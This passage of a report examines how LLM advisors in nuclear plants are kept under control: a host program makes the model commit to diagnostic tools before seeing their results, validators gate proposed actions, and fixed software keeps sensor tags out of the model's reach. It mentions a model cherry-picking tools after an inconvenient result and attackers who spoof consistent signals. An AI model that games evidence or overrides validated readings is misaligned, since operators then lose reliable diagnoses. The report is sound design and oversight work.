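| Another program's diagnosis | How often the program has been wrong about each fault | Assurance that it used different readings |

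Software can check some text by converting it to a number. If an operator reports that the pressure is "steady at about 2,200," the software can compare 2,200 psi with the sensor readings, with a wide error bound. "The valve looks shut" is harder to check because its reliability depends on whether the operator saw the valve itself or only an indicator light.

Majority voting is especially risky with documents. Three maintenance reports may all list a sensor as sound because the second and third were copied from the first. Their agreement then adds no information, as with level gauges that share a reference leg.

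### Who should decide what counts as evidence?

Developers can let the language model judge each piece of evidence, or they can have separate software control what the model may use. Nguyen, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic4PDM*, chose the second approach for diagnosing faults in bearings and motors. Their language models decide what to investigate, but a fixed program, the host, controls how the results can support a diagnosis:

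1. The model states which properties of the signal it still needs to examine.
2. The host offers tools that measure those properties.
3. The model commits to a set of tools before it receives any of their results.
4. The host tests each tool on known examples that resemble the current case.
5. If the tool passes, its result can count as support for a diagnosis. Otherwise, the result can only suggest further questions.
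6. The host checks the proposed diagnosis and records whether it meets the requirements.

The commitment in step 3 keeps the model from choosing more tools in that set because the first result was inconvenient. This partly addresses the circular reasoning that weakened the Ohio State program. The host also does not use the model's own confidence to decide how much a result can count. Nguyen and colleagues report that their system scored better overall than the methods they compared it with, and tests with parts of the system removed supported the value of these controls.

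However, the host tests the tool but does not check the sensor. A frequency analysis that works perfectly on the known examples may still give a wrong result if the current signal comes from a loose sensor. A nuclear version would need to validate the signal before step 1. The host also always reports a diagnosis, even one that fails the final check, so the display would have to make that failure obvious.

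Other systems check the model's proposed actions. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which rules or a simulation must approve every action before it reaches the equipment. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes a related system for chemical plants, warns that a validator with strict conditions may reject a helpful action.

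An advisor's inputs need checking even when its proposed actions are checked. If an advisor at Three Mile Island had proposed reducing the emergency injection because the pressurizer was full, a simulation that also mistakenly assumed the whole system was full of water could have made the proposal look safe. The validator needs independent evidence about the state of the plant.

A language model can still contribute evidence that a fixed program would miss. It might find a note that a technician replaced a transmitter yesterday, or that two supposedly independent gauges share a power supply. But there is little reason to let it overrule numerical checks by itself. In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to find abnormal hours in data from a simulated cooling system. In its best results, it found 99 percent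 of the abnormal hours, but only 73 percent of the hours it flagged were abnormal. These figures and its overall accuracy of 73 percent imply that it also flagged most of the normal hours. Newer models may do much better, but Kim's results show that stronger models can still combine evidence poorly.

It is safer to have fixed software calculate the residuals and assign the quality tags, and to let the language model request another check but not change a reading or remove its tag. If the model finds a reason to doubt a validated reading or trust a rejected one, it can show the operator that reason beside the original value. This matters most in an unusual accident, when the fixed software may reject a correct reading.

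### What regulators expect of the data

Regulators agree that AI systems need reliable data, but they are still working out what developers must demonstrate. In 2024, the Canadian, British and US regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. According to ExecutiveGov's *Data Integrity Key to AI Systems in Nuclear Industry, Regulatory Agencies Say*, the regulators called for developers to curate, validate and govern data throughout its life.

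The RegLab project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought regulators, plant operators and developers together to consider a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* lists data assurance as one of two major challenges. Participants wanted "high quality, well governed, representative datasets." The other was explainability, which they considered insufficient by itself where safety was at stake. An advisor can clearly explain a diagnosis even when it rests on a false sensor reading.

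Representative datasets help developers train and test a system, but they can't prevent a transmitter from failing later. The project's recommendations for future work address that problem more directly. In April 2026, the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reported that the group had proposed guidance on uncertainty standards, validation protocols and the limits within which an AI system may operate.

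In September 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report with a chapter on data, including their sources, management and fitness for use. The report offers expert opinion, not a consensus of the agency's member states. The IAEA is also starting research on the security of nuclear AI systems, and Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* lists data manipulation among the risks. Deliberate manipulation could be harder to detect than an ordinary fault, because an attacker who controls several signals can choose false values that satisfy a heat balance.

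Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who considered existing regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence" but thought verifying explainability would be more complicated. The NRC held a public workshop in September 2026 on its progress with regulatory and technical questions about AI. Its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* also calls for high-quality data, as part of a goal to make the agency's own staff more productive.

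The conditions the NRC set in 2000 for on-line monitoring are a more specific starting point for live instrument readings. A utility could apply the conditions on drift, model uncertainty and whole-system tests to the numbers given to a language model, but it would need new tests for the logs, manuals and operators' statements in the same prompt.
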